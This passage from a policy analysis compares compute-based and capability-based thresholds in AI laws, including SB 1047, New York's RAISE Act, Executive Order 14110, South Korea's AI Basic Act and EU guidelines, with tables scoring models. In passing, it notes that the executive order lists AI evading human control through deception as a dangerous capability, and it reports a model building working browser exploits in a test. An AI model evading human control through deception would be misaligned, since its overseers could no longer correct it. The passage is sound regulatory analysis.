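Legislators also choose a compute threshold based on how many models it will cover. In a 2025 study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as methods improve.

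Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run in each year by extrapolating spending, chip performance and the length of runs, then assumed that the sizes of other models would follow the historical distribution below it. A slower scenario gave 10 models by 2027, and a faster one gave 80. If the middle projection is right, the number of models covered by a 10^26 FLOP threshold would stay between 10 and 20 for less than a year.

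The latest counts are lower, but they run only to mid-2025. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP contains 33, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. The number of models at or above that threshold had therefore already passed the 10-to-20 range. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26.

A count of two models in mid-2025 is consistent with a projection of 10 by the end of the year. Kaplan's disclosure is a better reason to doubt the projection of 30 by January 2027. Anthropic is one of the few companies that can afford such runs, and it kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26. If public estimates for other developers are also too high, some models that outsiders place above 10^26 are actually below it. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted each pre-training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built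 on it are one entry. The count would be higher under a law that treats every released version as a separate model.

### Eight models under the four triggers

The table below applies the triggers to eight released models. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI and the capability scores from Ho and colleagues. The compute cut-off is 10^25 FLOP. The capability cut-off is 2.0, slightly above the 1.97 scored by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both cut-offs are illustrative, and no law uses this capability scale.

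| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Compute alone | Capability alone | "Either" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
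| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.16 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Compute and capability give different results for five of the eight models. GPT-4 is the weak high-compute model. It led the field in 2023, and a fixed compute threshold still covers it even though much smaller models have since overtaken it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, is the capable low-compute model. It outscores Claude Opus 4 with less than a fifteenth of the compute, if the estimates are right.

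Age explains only part of the disagreement. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o4-mini about two months apart in 2025. GPT-4.5 used at least six times as much compute by these estimates, but it scored 0.38 lower. That gap equals about eight months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured for leading models.

The selection deliberately includes clear mismatches, so five in eight does not estimate how often compute and capability disagree in general. A random sample of all models would contain many small, weak ones on which the two measures agree, but those models are of little interest to a regulator. Disagreement is probably much more common near the thresholds, where the choice of trigger matters.

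### How much depends on the cut-offs and estimates

Moving either cut-off changes the results considerably. The next table counts how many of the eight models each trigger covers.

| Cut-offs | Compute alone | Capability alone | "Either" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, score 2.0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP, score 2.2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP, score 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP, score 2.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

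Raising the capability cut-off from 2.0 to 2.2, a difference of only four or five months of progress at the frontier, removes GPT-4.5 and o1-mini from the capable group. Raising the compute cut-off to 10^26 has a bigger effect, leaving Claude Opus 4 as the only model covered by compute alone. Because Claude Opus 4 also scores high on capability, an "either" trigger then gives the same result as a capability trigger. The only benefit of including compute at that level is being able to act before capability test results exist.

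The compute estimates are also uncertain enough to change which models a threshold covers. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the higher threshold of 10^26. If the true figure is below that threshold, a rule based on compute alone and a rule requiring both triggers would each cover none of the eight models. In Epoch AI's wider database, a speculative estimate may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

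Epoch AI estimated the compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 from their benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by the average factor, the model is above 10^26. If the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too high by a factor of 5, both models are below 10^25 and none of the four triggers would cover them.

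This method also hides the disagreement the table is meant to show. It assumes that a model's compute is typical for its scores, so a model trained inefficiently gets an estimate that is too low. GPT-4.5 may be such a case. Its estimate is only 1.7 times that of GPT-4o, but the losses oaoage lists, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, suggest a larger gap in pre-training, though better data could also explain some of the difference in loss. If GPT-4.5 did use several times more compute than the table shows, it is a stronger example of high compute producing only moderate capability.

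The capability scores also have weaknesses. Ho and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning and ran o4-mini on its high reasoning setting, and both would probably score lower with less time to reason. A single score also averages over different skills. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A regulator who tested only coding would therefore sort the models differently.

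Results from a test of dangerous skills could differ even more from a general score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. Neither a FLOP count nor a general index measures that skill directly.

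All eight models are well behind the current frontier. Newer models get capability scores soon after release. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' approach with different units, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 a year later. Compute is harder for outsiders to establish, as the guesses about Claude Opus show. A regulator that can demand training records could establish it and find out how often the two measures disagree for current frontier models.

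## Triggers that either compute or capability can set off

A law can cover small but capable models such as o4-mini by applying to any highly capable model, whether or not its compute is high. Senator Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, had a capability trigger like this when the state senate passed it on May 21, 2024, but no longer had it by July 3.

### The two definitions in SB 1047

The May text covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 on benchmarks commonly used for leading general models. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, explained that this second trigger would keep powerful models covered as training became more efficient.

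Because the standard stayed at its 2024 level, the branch would have covered models that were cheaper to train every year. After three years, a developer could match the 2024 standard with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency improved at the older estimated rate, or with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it improved sixfold a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so at the same prices these runs would cost about $6 million and $460,000.

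The standard also referred to a model that probably did not exist. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a developer would have had to extrapolate from them. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, scaling GPT-4o up to 10^26 FLOP gives a score of about 1.93. Scaling up the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 2.14, if that version used as much compute as the June one. The branch would cover GPT-4.5, which scores 2.09, if the developer started from GPT-4o but not if it started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would cover o4-mini, which scores 2.47, in both cases.

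The wording also required the expectation of high performance to come from the quantity of compute, whereas a distilled model performs well largely because of the larger model it imitates. A court might still have read the branch to include distilled models, since that was its purpose, but a developer could have argued from the text that it excluded them.

The final text dropped the branch and added a second requirement, a training cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the developer would calculate this cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The bill also covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Another firm, Foley & Lardner (2024), noted in July 2024 that the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million covered roughly the same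 models. This may be why the change from "or" to "and" attracted little notice. Harned, a lawyer at a third firm, even described the bill in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* as covering models that met either the compute or the cost threshold.

The bill priced compute at market rates, so the cost condition was in effect a second compute threshold, which would have risen as prices fell. If prices halved, a model would need about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. The bill let a state agency reset the FLOP figure from 2027 but left the cost figure in the statute. If the agency had lowered the FLOP figure to 10^25 to cover efficient models, it would have covered almost none of them, because they would still have cost less than $100 million.

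### Two hypothetical models

Suppose two developers train models in 2027, and computing still costs what it did in 2024. The first builds a harmless mathematics tutor that does as well on general benchmarks as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, which is ordinary performance by 2027. The second builds a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly any human expert, and trains it efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

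| | Tutor | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training cost | $5 million | $80 million |
| General performance | Equal to the 2024 standard | Far above it |
| May 2024 text | Covered (false positive) | Covered |
| Final text | Not covered | Not covered (false negative) |

The May text covers the hacking model but also burdens the tutor's developer, while the final text covers neither model. Both errors grow over time, because each year more harmless models reach a fixed 2024 standard and more dangerous ones can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

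Some real models fit the second column. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the final text of SB 1047 would not have covered them had it become law. The May text almost certainly would have, because they are far stronger than any model from 2024.

### Objections to the capability branch

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the definition in spring 2024. In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, the coalition said there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant and that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected that the bill equated size with risk, and so would burden responsible developers of strong models while missing small, malicious ones.

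The complaint about uncertainty was sound. The committee itself asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used, although it understood that a moving target is hard to define. The other two complaints apply better to the compute threshold than to the capability branch, which legislators had added to keep the bill from becoming obsolete and to cover smaller models. But the capability branch only partly addressed the complaint about small, malicious models, because it relied on general benchmarks, and a narrow model built for one harmful task could do badly on those.

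Wiener's reply mostly defended the compute threshold. Wiener argued that performance rises predictably with compute and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in models larger than any yet trained, so 10^26 FLOP was a sensible point at which to begin testing. Wiener also promised to work on clarifying which future models the capability branch would cover. The bill's campaign site, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the scope as models above 10^26 FLOP "and other models with similar capabilities", and added that these models would cost over $100 million to train. The cost figure was fair for models above 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but the capability branch was meant to reach models that cost less.

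Supporters also had a better answer: a covered model was not necessarily subject to all of the bill's duties. Under the April draft, a developer could avoid most of them by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, such as substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction. The tutor's developer could have done this. Later drafts called the provision the limited duty exemption, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed eliminating it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this change made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. An "either" trigger depends on such an exemption more than other triggers do, because it covers more harmless models.

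### The Center for AI Policy's proposals

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had proposed a wider "either" trigger in 2023. Its draft would have required a federal license for "frontier AI", and a model could qualify by its benchmark score, parameter count, training data size or training cost. Either a score of 70 percent on MMLU or training on more than a trillion tokens was enough by itself. In the debate that followed on the forum LessWrong, participants put the parameter threshold at 70 or 80 billion, and one endorsed a cost threshold of $10 million.

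Because parameters and tokens were tested separately, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on slightly more than a trillion tokens would need a license, at about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with just under 70 billion parameters trained on just under a trillion tokens would not need one, despite using about ten times the compute. One critic pointed out that the token test alone covered nearly every language model released in the previous six months, including Llama, Falcon and StarCoder.

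The benchmark test drew similar complaints. The Center had set its threshold just above the 68.9 percent that Meta's Llama 2, the best open model at the time, scored on MMLU. Another commenter said that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had already passed 70 percent and called them "laughably far from threats". Someone with very little compute could therefore need a federal license for improving a free model by two percentage points.

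The Center's executive director, Thomas Larsen, dropped the data test in response and promised to exempt existing open-source models, but he defended the breadth of the rest. He argued that the definition set out which models the agency would have legal authority over, and that clearly harmless ones could use a fast-track exemption. Larsen also thought there was little point in regulating models below the level of Llama 2, since anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2 instead. A critic replied that an agency with thousands of applications would either become a nuisance to everyone or approve them all without looking. The critic has the stronger case, because a fast track reduces the work for each application, but every developer above the threshold still has to find out that it needs an exemption.

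By April 2024 the Center had replaced this list with tiers. Its *Release* (2024) announced a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through clause by clause. The bill sorted systems by level of concern:

- Low concern: a system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run. It had no restrictions.
- Medium concern: a system that used at least 10^24 FLOP and met no condition for a higher tier. Its developer had to register a training plan in advance and test the system every month.
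- High concern: a system with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or near the frontier. It needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.
- Extremely high concern: a system that called for still more precautions.

If a medium-concern system reached 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, it became high concern, and its developer had to stop training and report it. Compute of 10^24 FLOP therefore triggered the testing duty, and a single benchmark score could then trigger the permit duty. But capability could no longer bring in a model below the compute threshold, because the bill deemed every such system to be of low concern, at least initially, and required no tests that might show otherwise. The Center had moved from an "either" trigger to something much closer to a minimum compute threshold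 followed by capability tests.

The bill's breadth remained controversial. Neil Chilson charged in *Reason* magazine that it would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe (2024) replied for the Center in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather forecasting. By thezvi's account, weather forecasting was among the uses that qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a small burden but not quite an exemption. thezvi's more serious worry was that the fast track depended on a system's purpose when it should depend on its capabilities. The list of qualifying uses also included image generators, and a developer could build a narrow product on a very capable model.

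### Distillation as a second way in

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, also had two branches, but the second depended on a model's origin and required no measurement of capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a model could qualify through its own training if it used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It could also qualify if it was distilled from a model that already qualified and had a compute cost of $5 million.

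A model's origin is easier to establish than its capability. Before training begins, when no benchmark score exists, a developer already knows whether it will train the model on another model's output. Origin is also a reasonable sign of capability, because distillation can preserve much of a large model's skill. But a trigger based on origin would cover a customer-service model distilled from a frontier model, which may have kept nothing dangerous. It would also miss a small model that became highly capable through its own reasoning training, because that model was not distilled from a covered one.

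The act's duties also applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model but had no duties, because it would not have been a large developer. The distillation branch therefore mainly stopped large companies from releasing small, capable versions of their own models outside the act. Limiting the duties to large developers protected small ones but missed independent distillers. Later amendments brought much of the act into line with California's SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

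Distillation can also cross borders. Harned describes a company that trains a large model, never offers it in the European Union, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it there. A rule based on origin would have to count parent models that were never on the local market, and regulators may struggle to get records about them. The EU avoids some of this difficulty because the European Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its compute.

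### What developers below the compute line must find out

An "either" trigger covers capable small models, but it also requires developers far below the compute threshold to work out whether the law applies to them. Under the May text of SB 1047, such a developer would have had to choose benchmarks, forecast its model's performance on them, and estimate what a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would have scored, all before training.

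Large developers make such forecasts anyway by doing a series of small training runs, but a small developer may train only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful legal and technical check costs $100,000. That adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $100 million run, but more than 20 percent to the cost of a $460,000 run, the lowest estimate above for matching the 2024 standard after three years.

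Misjudging whether a model was covered would also have been risky. The April draft protected developers who made a good-faith error about whether a covered model was hazardous, if they reported it promptly and stopped operating the model. The committee's summary mentions no such protection for an error about whether the model was covered. Civil penalties for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor.

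Cloud companies would have had the same problem, because the bill required them to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. That amount was fixed under the compute branch, but it shrank every year under the capability branch as training methods improved. A cloud company also knows much less than its customer about how efficiently the customer trains.

### Testing only where there is reason to expect high capability

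A legislature could limit this burden by requiring tests only from developers who have reason to expect a highly capable model. The May text used a similar phrase, but there the expectation alone brought a model under the law, even if the finished model turned out to be weak. It would be better to use the expectation to decide who must test, and the test result to decide whether the law covers the model.

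In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, a full "either" trigger required 960 tests, missed 1 dangerous model and wrongly covered 145 harmless ones. Suppose evaluators instead test only the low-compute models to which "reason to expect" applies, and that these are 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 100 of the 950 harmless ones. If the tests are as accurate as before, the law requires 108 tests, misses about 2.8 dangerous models and wrongly covers 60 harmless ones. Testing every low-compute model is worth it only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 47 times as bad as covering a harmless one, before counting the cost of the 852 extra tests.

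If the duty applied only to developers who actually expected high capability, developers would have an incentive not to check. The statute should instead list facts that count as a reason to expect it and that a developer cannot easily avoid knowing, such as distillation or fine-tuning from a covered model, or a score near a published line on a named public benchmark. A developer using a new training method, without building on a covered model, might still have a very capable model before anyone had reason to expect it. This is another argument for letting the regulator order tests below the compute line.

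A named agency could also publish the benchmarks, the scores that count and a FLOP figure below which developers may assume they are not covered. This would answer the California committee's question about who decides. The figure would need regular revision, because at sixfold progress developers could, within three years, train 2024-level models below even the Center's line of 10^24 FLOP. The statute would also have to give the agency this power clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that if Congress copied the May text without naming an agency to set the yearly figure, developers could challenge any figure in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

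Critics of the Center's 2023 draft suggested setting the capability threshold as a percentage of the best current model's performance. This would exempt the tutor in the example above and most small developers, because the threshold would rise as the best models improved. But a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. A moving threshold suits duties meant for unfamiliar capabilities, while a law aimed at a particular danger needs a fixed threshold on a test of that danger. Fewer harmless models would reach that threshold than would reach one based on general benchmarks, like those in SB 1047.

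## Triggers that require both compute and capability

A trigger that requires both compute and capability is meant to exempt large models that are not dangerous. How many it exempts depends on the condition the law adds to the compute threshold. Lawmakers have rarely used a test score as that condition. SB 1047's final text added a minimum training cost, and other rules have added a description of what the model is for, what kind of output it produces or how advanced it is.

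### Two definitions in Executive Order 14110

Section 3(k) of President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that met all of several conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts), and be applicable in many contexts. It had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to reach them. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

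The reporting duties in section 4.2 had a different trigger. The Commerce Secretary was to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, regardless of parameter count or performance, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

The definition and the interim rule covered different models. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 1 percent of the compute that triggered a report, but the model met the definition if it was good enough at hacking. A mediocre chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP had to be reported even though it did not meet the definition. A protein-design model trained on genetic sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP also had to be reported, even though it had not learned from broad data,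 as the definition required.

The definition would have been very hard to use for reporting. Companies had to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" training and how they were protecting it from attackers, but a developer has no finished model to test at that stage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that "high levels of performance" is a matter of judgment, unlike a FLOP total. The order named no benchmark or passing score. Even the size condition was vague, since lawyers could argue about whether 12 billion parameters counts as "tens of billions".

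The words "could be easily modified" caused a further difficulty. They were included because someone with access to the weights can often add a skill or remove a safeguard with little effort. But they meant that a low score on the finished model was not enough to show that it fell outside the definition. A developer would also have had to try every easy modification and show that none of them brought the model within the definition.

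Although the FLOP count alone determined who had to report, the definition had two uses. It showed the standards agency NIST which models its guidelines on adversarial testing were mainly for, and a vague boundary does little harm in guidance. It also gave the Commerce Department a statement of purpose to work from when it set the technical conditions. *Legal Considerations* argues that this structure, a broad definition plus an explicit instruction to an agency to write a precise one, would probably survive the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision if Congress copied it into a statute.

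Section 4.2(c) of the order set a capability trigger but provisionally defined it by compute. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department defined those capabilities, a model was presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a large, fast-networked cluster in a single data center. The cluster condition exempted very few models. The order's reporting rule for clusters started at 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size running at 40 percent of capacity needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Almost anyone training such a model would want at least that much hardware. The condition could mainly exempt developers who split a training run between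 sites, which doesn't affect whether a model can hack.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills back to the order.

### The Romney-Reed framework and bill

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. Their outline, archived in AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would have covered only future models that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and met a second condition. They had to be either general-purpose models "able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or models "intended to be used for" bioengineering, chemical engineering,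 cybersecurity or nuclear development.

Generality refers to the range of things a model can do, and intended use depends on the developer's plans, so neither part of the added condition sets a level of performance. Developers know both before training, so the framework could require them to notify the government before starting a run. They would need a license before release, and an evaluation of their safeguards would determine how widely they could share the model.

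The senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the outline into a bill in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the 10^26 threshold and the generality condition almost word for word. It replaced intended use with design, so a specialized model counted if its developer had designed it for outputs "relating to" biology, chemistry, cyber capabilities, nuclear development or radioactive materials. Design is somewhat easier to prove than intention because training data and internal plans provide evidence of it. But "relating to biology" also covers a model built to read medical scans.

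The condition would have exempted large models that were both narrow and outside the listed fields, such as a weather or driving model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But nearly all training at this scale goes into general language models, and even a weak one is general-purpose. The bill would therefore have covered almost the same models as a compute threshold alone.

The bill's list of dangerous fields added little coverage because its 10^26 FLOP threshold was too high for specialized biology models, which would hardly ever reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, which puts most of them far below that threshold. Naming a field adds coverage only when the field gets its own, lower FLOP threshold. Executive Order 14110 had handled this better by setting a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its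 general one.

The bill also required a covered model to be "accessible to users in the United States". This fits badly with the rest of the text, which counts someone as a developer as soon as they take steps to start a training run, before anyone outside the company can use the model. Read literally, the bill would not have applied to a model until its release, although it imposed cybersecurity standards on developers and required them to evaluate the model before deploying it. A court would probably have read the phrase to include models that developers meant to release there. That reading would still exclude a model that a company kept entirely for its own use, unless employees count as users.

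Only models already covered by the law would have undergone capability testing. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation comparing what a person could do with the model to what they could do without one, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The office would have had 90 days to review the results and could have blocked a release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes a "presumption of approval". Knowingly releasing a blocked model would have carried a sentence of up to 10 years in prison. A model that showed no dangerous ability would have passed the review but remained covered by the law, so its developer would still have had to meet the security standards.

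The bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to send Congress any recommended changes to its definition at least every two years, based on what models could do in the listed fields, but it gave no one the power to make those changes. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. The threshold would therefore have been 36 times too high when Congress received its first recommendation. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

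### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect with its enforcement decree on January 22, 2026, combines a compute threshold with other conditions. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), AI counts as large-scale only if its training used at least 10^26 FLOP, it applies "cutting-edge AI technology", and it is "likely to have widespread and significant impacts on fundamental human rights". A company whose AI meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

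Lawyers did not all read the drafts this way. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, on the September 2025 drafts, at one point described the duties as applying to systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Under that reading, the ministry could have applied the duties to a capable model below the compute threshold. A summary by another firm, BKL, treated both conditions as required, and so does DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, which covers the decree's July 2026 amendment. The reading that requires both conditions is almost certainly right.

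The two added conditions depend on judgment rather than test results. A model's technology is "cutting-edge" only relative to whatever else is in use, and the impact condition is a prediction about society that depends on who uses the model and for what. Baker Botts described draft guidelines with three ways to establish compute: theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs. No source gives a benchmark or score for the other two conditions. A company has to form its own view, and the ministry can investigate and order it to correct a violation.

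The software industry group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on the draft decree in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025). It asked for a simple procedure in which a company could submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no risk of widespread, serious harm. The draft already covered only models that posed such a risk, so a harmless model was exempt in principle, but BSA noticed that the draft lacked a way to establish whether a model was harmless. BSA also objected to using compute at all, arguing that a heavily trained model is not necessarily a risky one. That is a fair criticism of a trigger based on compute alone, but a weaker criticism of a rule that also requires a risk of serious harm, provided that someone actually applies the risk condition.

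Large models stop meeting the cutting-edge condition as they age. The technology in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 may be ordinary by 2029, and the developer could then argue that the duties no longer apply. This removes one kind of false positive without requiring an amendment to the law, but an old model can still be as useful to an attacker as it was when it was new.

The cutting-edge condition also works against the compute threshold, because advanced training methods largely serve to get more capability out of less compute. The developers with the best methods are therefore the most likely to meet the condition and the least likely to need 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, which suggests how much Korea's rule could miss.

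When the draft came out in September 2025, the Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the compute standard, though the government expected some to. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok-3 was more than four times the threshold, so the report was probably wrong about that model unless the estimate was far off. In January 2026, Asia News Network still expected the technical thresholds to cover only "a very limited set of advanced models" (*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

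*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the government had narrowed its rules to reach as few companies as possible. The penalties support that view. According to DLA Piper, a company that neglects the safety duties is first ordered to correct the violation, and faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it ignores the order. Investigations and fines are also on hold for at least the first year, except in very serious cases such as loss of life.

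Korea regulates some smaller models through a separate category, "high-impact AI", which depends on how a system is used and has no compute threshold. It includes systems for hiring, lending, medical care, nuclear safety and transport. A small model that screens loan applications therefore falls under it, but a small model that is excellent at breaking into computers does so only if someone uses it in one of the listed fields.

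### Type of output in the EU guidelines

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines pair a much lower compute threshold with a capability condition that is much easier to check. The EU AI Act puts basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models by their generality and competence at a wide range of tasks, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

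The Commission reasoned that a model that produces language can usually do many things, because language lets it communicate, store knowledge and reason. Output type therefore serves as a proxy for generality. The provider first decides whether its model meets the criterion, and the Commission's AI Office can disagree. Neither needs to run a test, because a developer knows what type of output its model will produce before training starts.

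The criterion excludes large models that produce other outputs, such as game moves or weather forecasts. It is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that transcribes speech produces text and may have used 10^24 FLOP in training, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only one narrow task. A model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

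The rule does little to separate strong language models from weak ones. Training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^23 FLOP, and the rule covers such a model if it generates text, however poor. This matters less than it would under the Senate bill because the rule's duties are mostly paperwork. The Act's heavier duties depend on a separate presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

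Executive Order 14110 used the same figure of 10^23. Its interim rule covered biological models at that level but not chatbots, whereas the EU guidelines cover chatbots but not models that produce only protein sequences. Each choice makes sense because the order was meant to identify security threats, while the guidelines are meant to identify models that other companies build many products on.

### The diffusion rule's comparison with open-weight models

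The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, came closer than any other binding American rule to including a capability condition. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

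The rule exempted closed models, even dangerous ones, if anyone could download a better model, because blocking exports achieves little when foreign buyers already have an alternative. That condition made sense for an export rule but would be a poor one for a safety law, because a second dangerous model can still add to the harm. For example, its developer might sell it with better tools or to customers who would never have set up an open-weight model themselves.

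As with other export controls, the exporter would have had to judge first whether the exemption applied, and the department could have disagreed. One model is clearly "less powerful" than another only when it is worse at everything. A closed model might trail the best open-weight model in general knowledge but lead it at finding software flaws, the skill that should matter most in an export rule. The comparison would therefore need to cover each dangerous skill separately.

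The exemption also would have let one developer, perhaps a Chinese company, free every weaker closed model in the United States from the license requirement by releasing a strong open-weight model. This hardly mattered in early 2025, because few models had passed 10^26 FLOP. It would matter more now that Chinese open-weight models are close behind the leading American ones.

### Four models under these rules

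The table applies the rules to four hypothetical models. The chatbot is closed, outdated and weaker than the best open-weight model. The hacking model from the discussion of SB 1047 has tens of billions of parameters. All four are on sale in the United States, the EU and South Korea.

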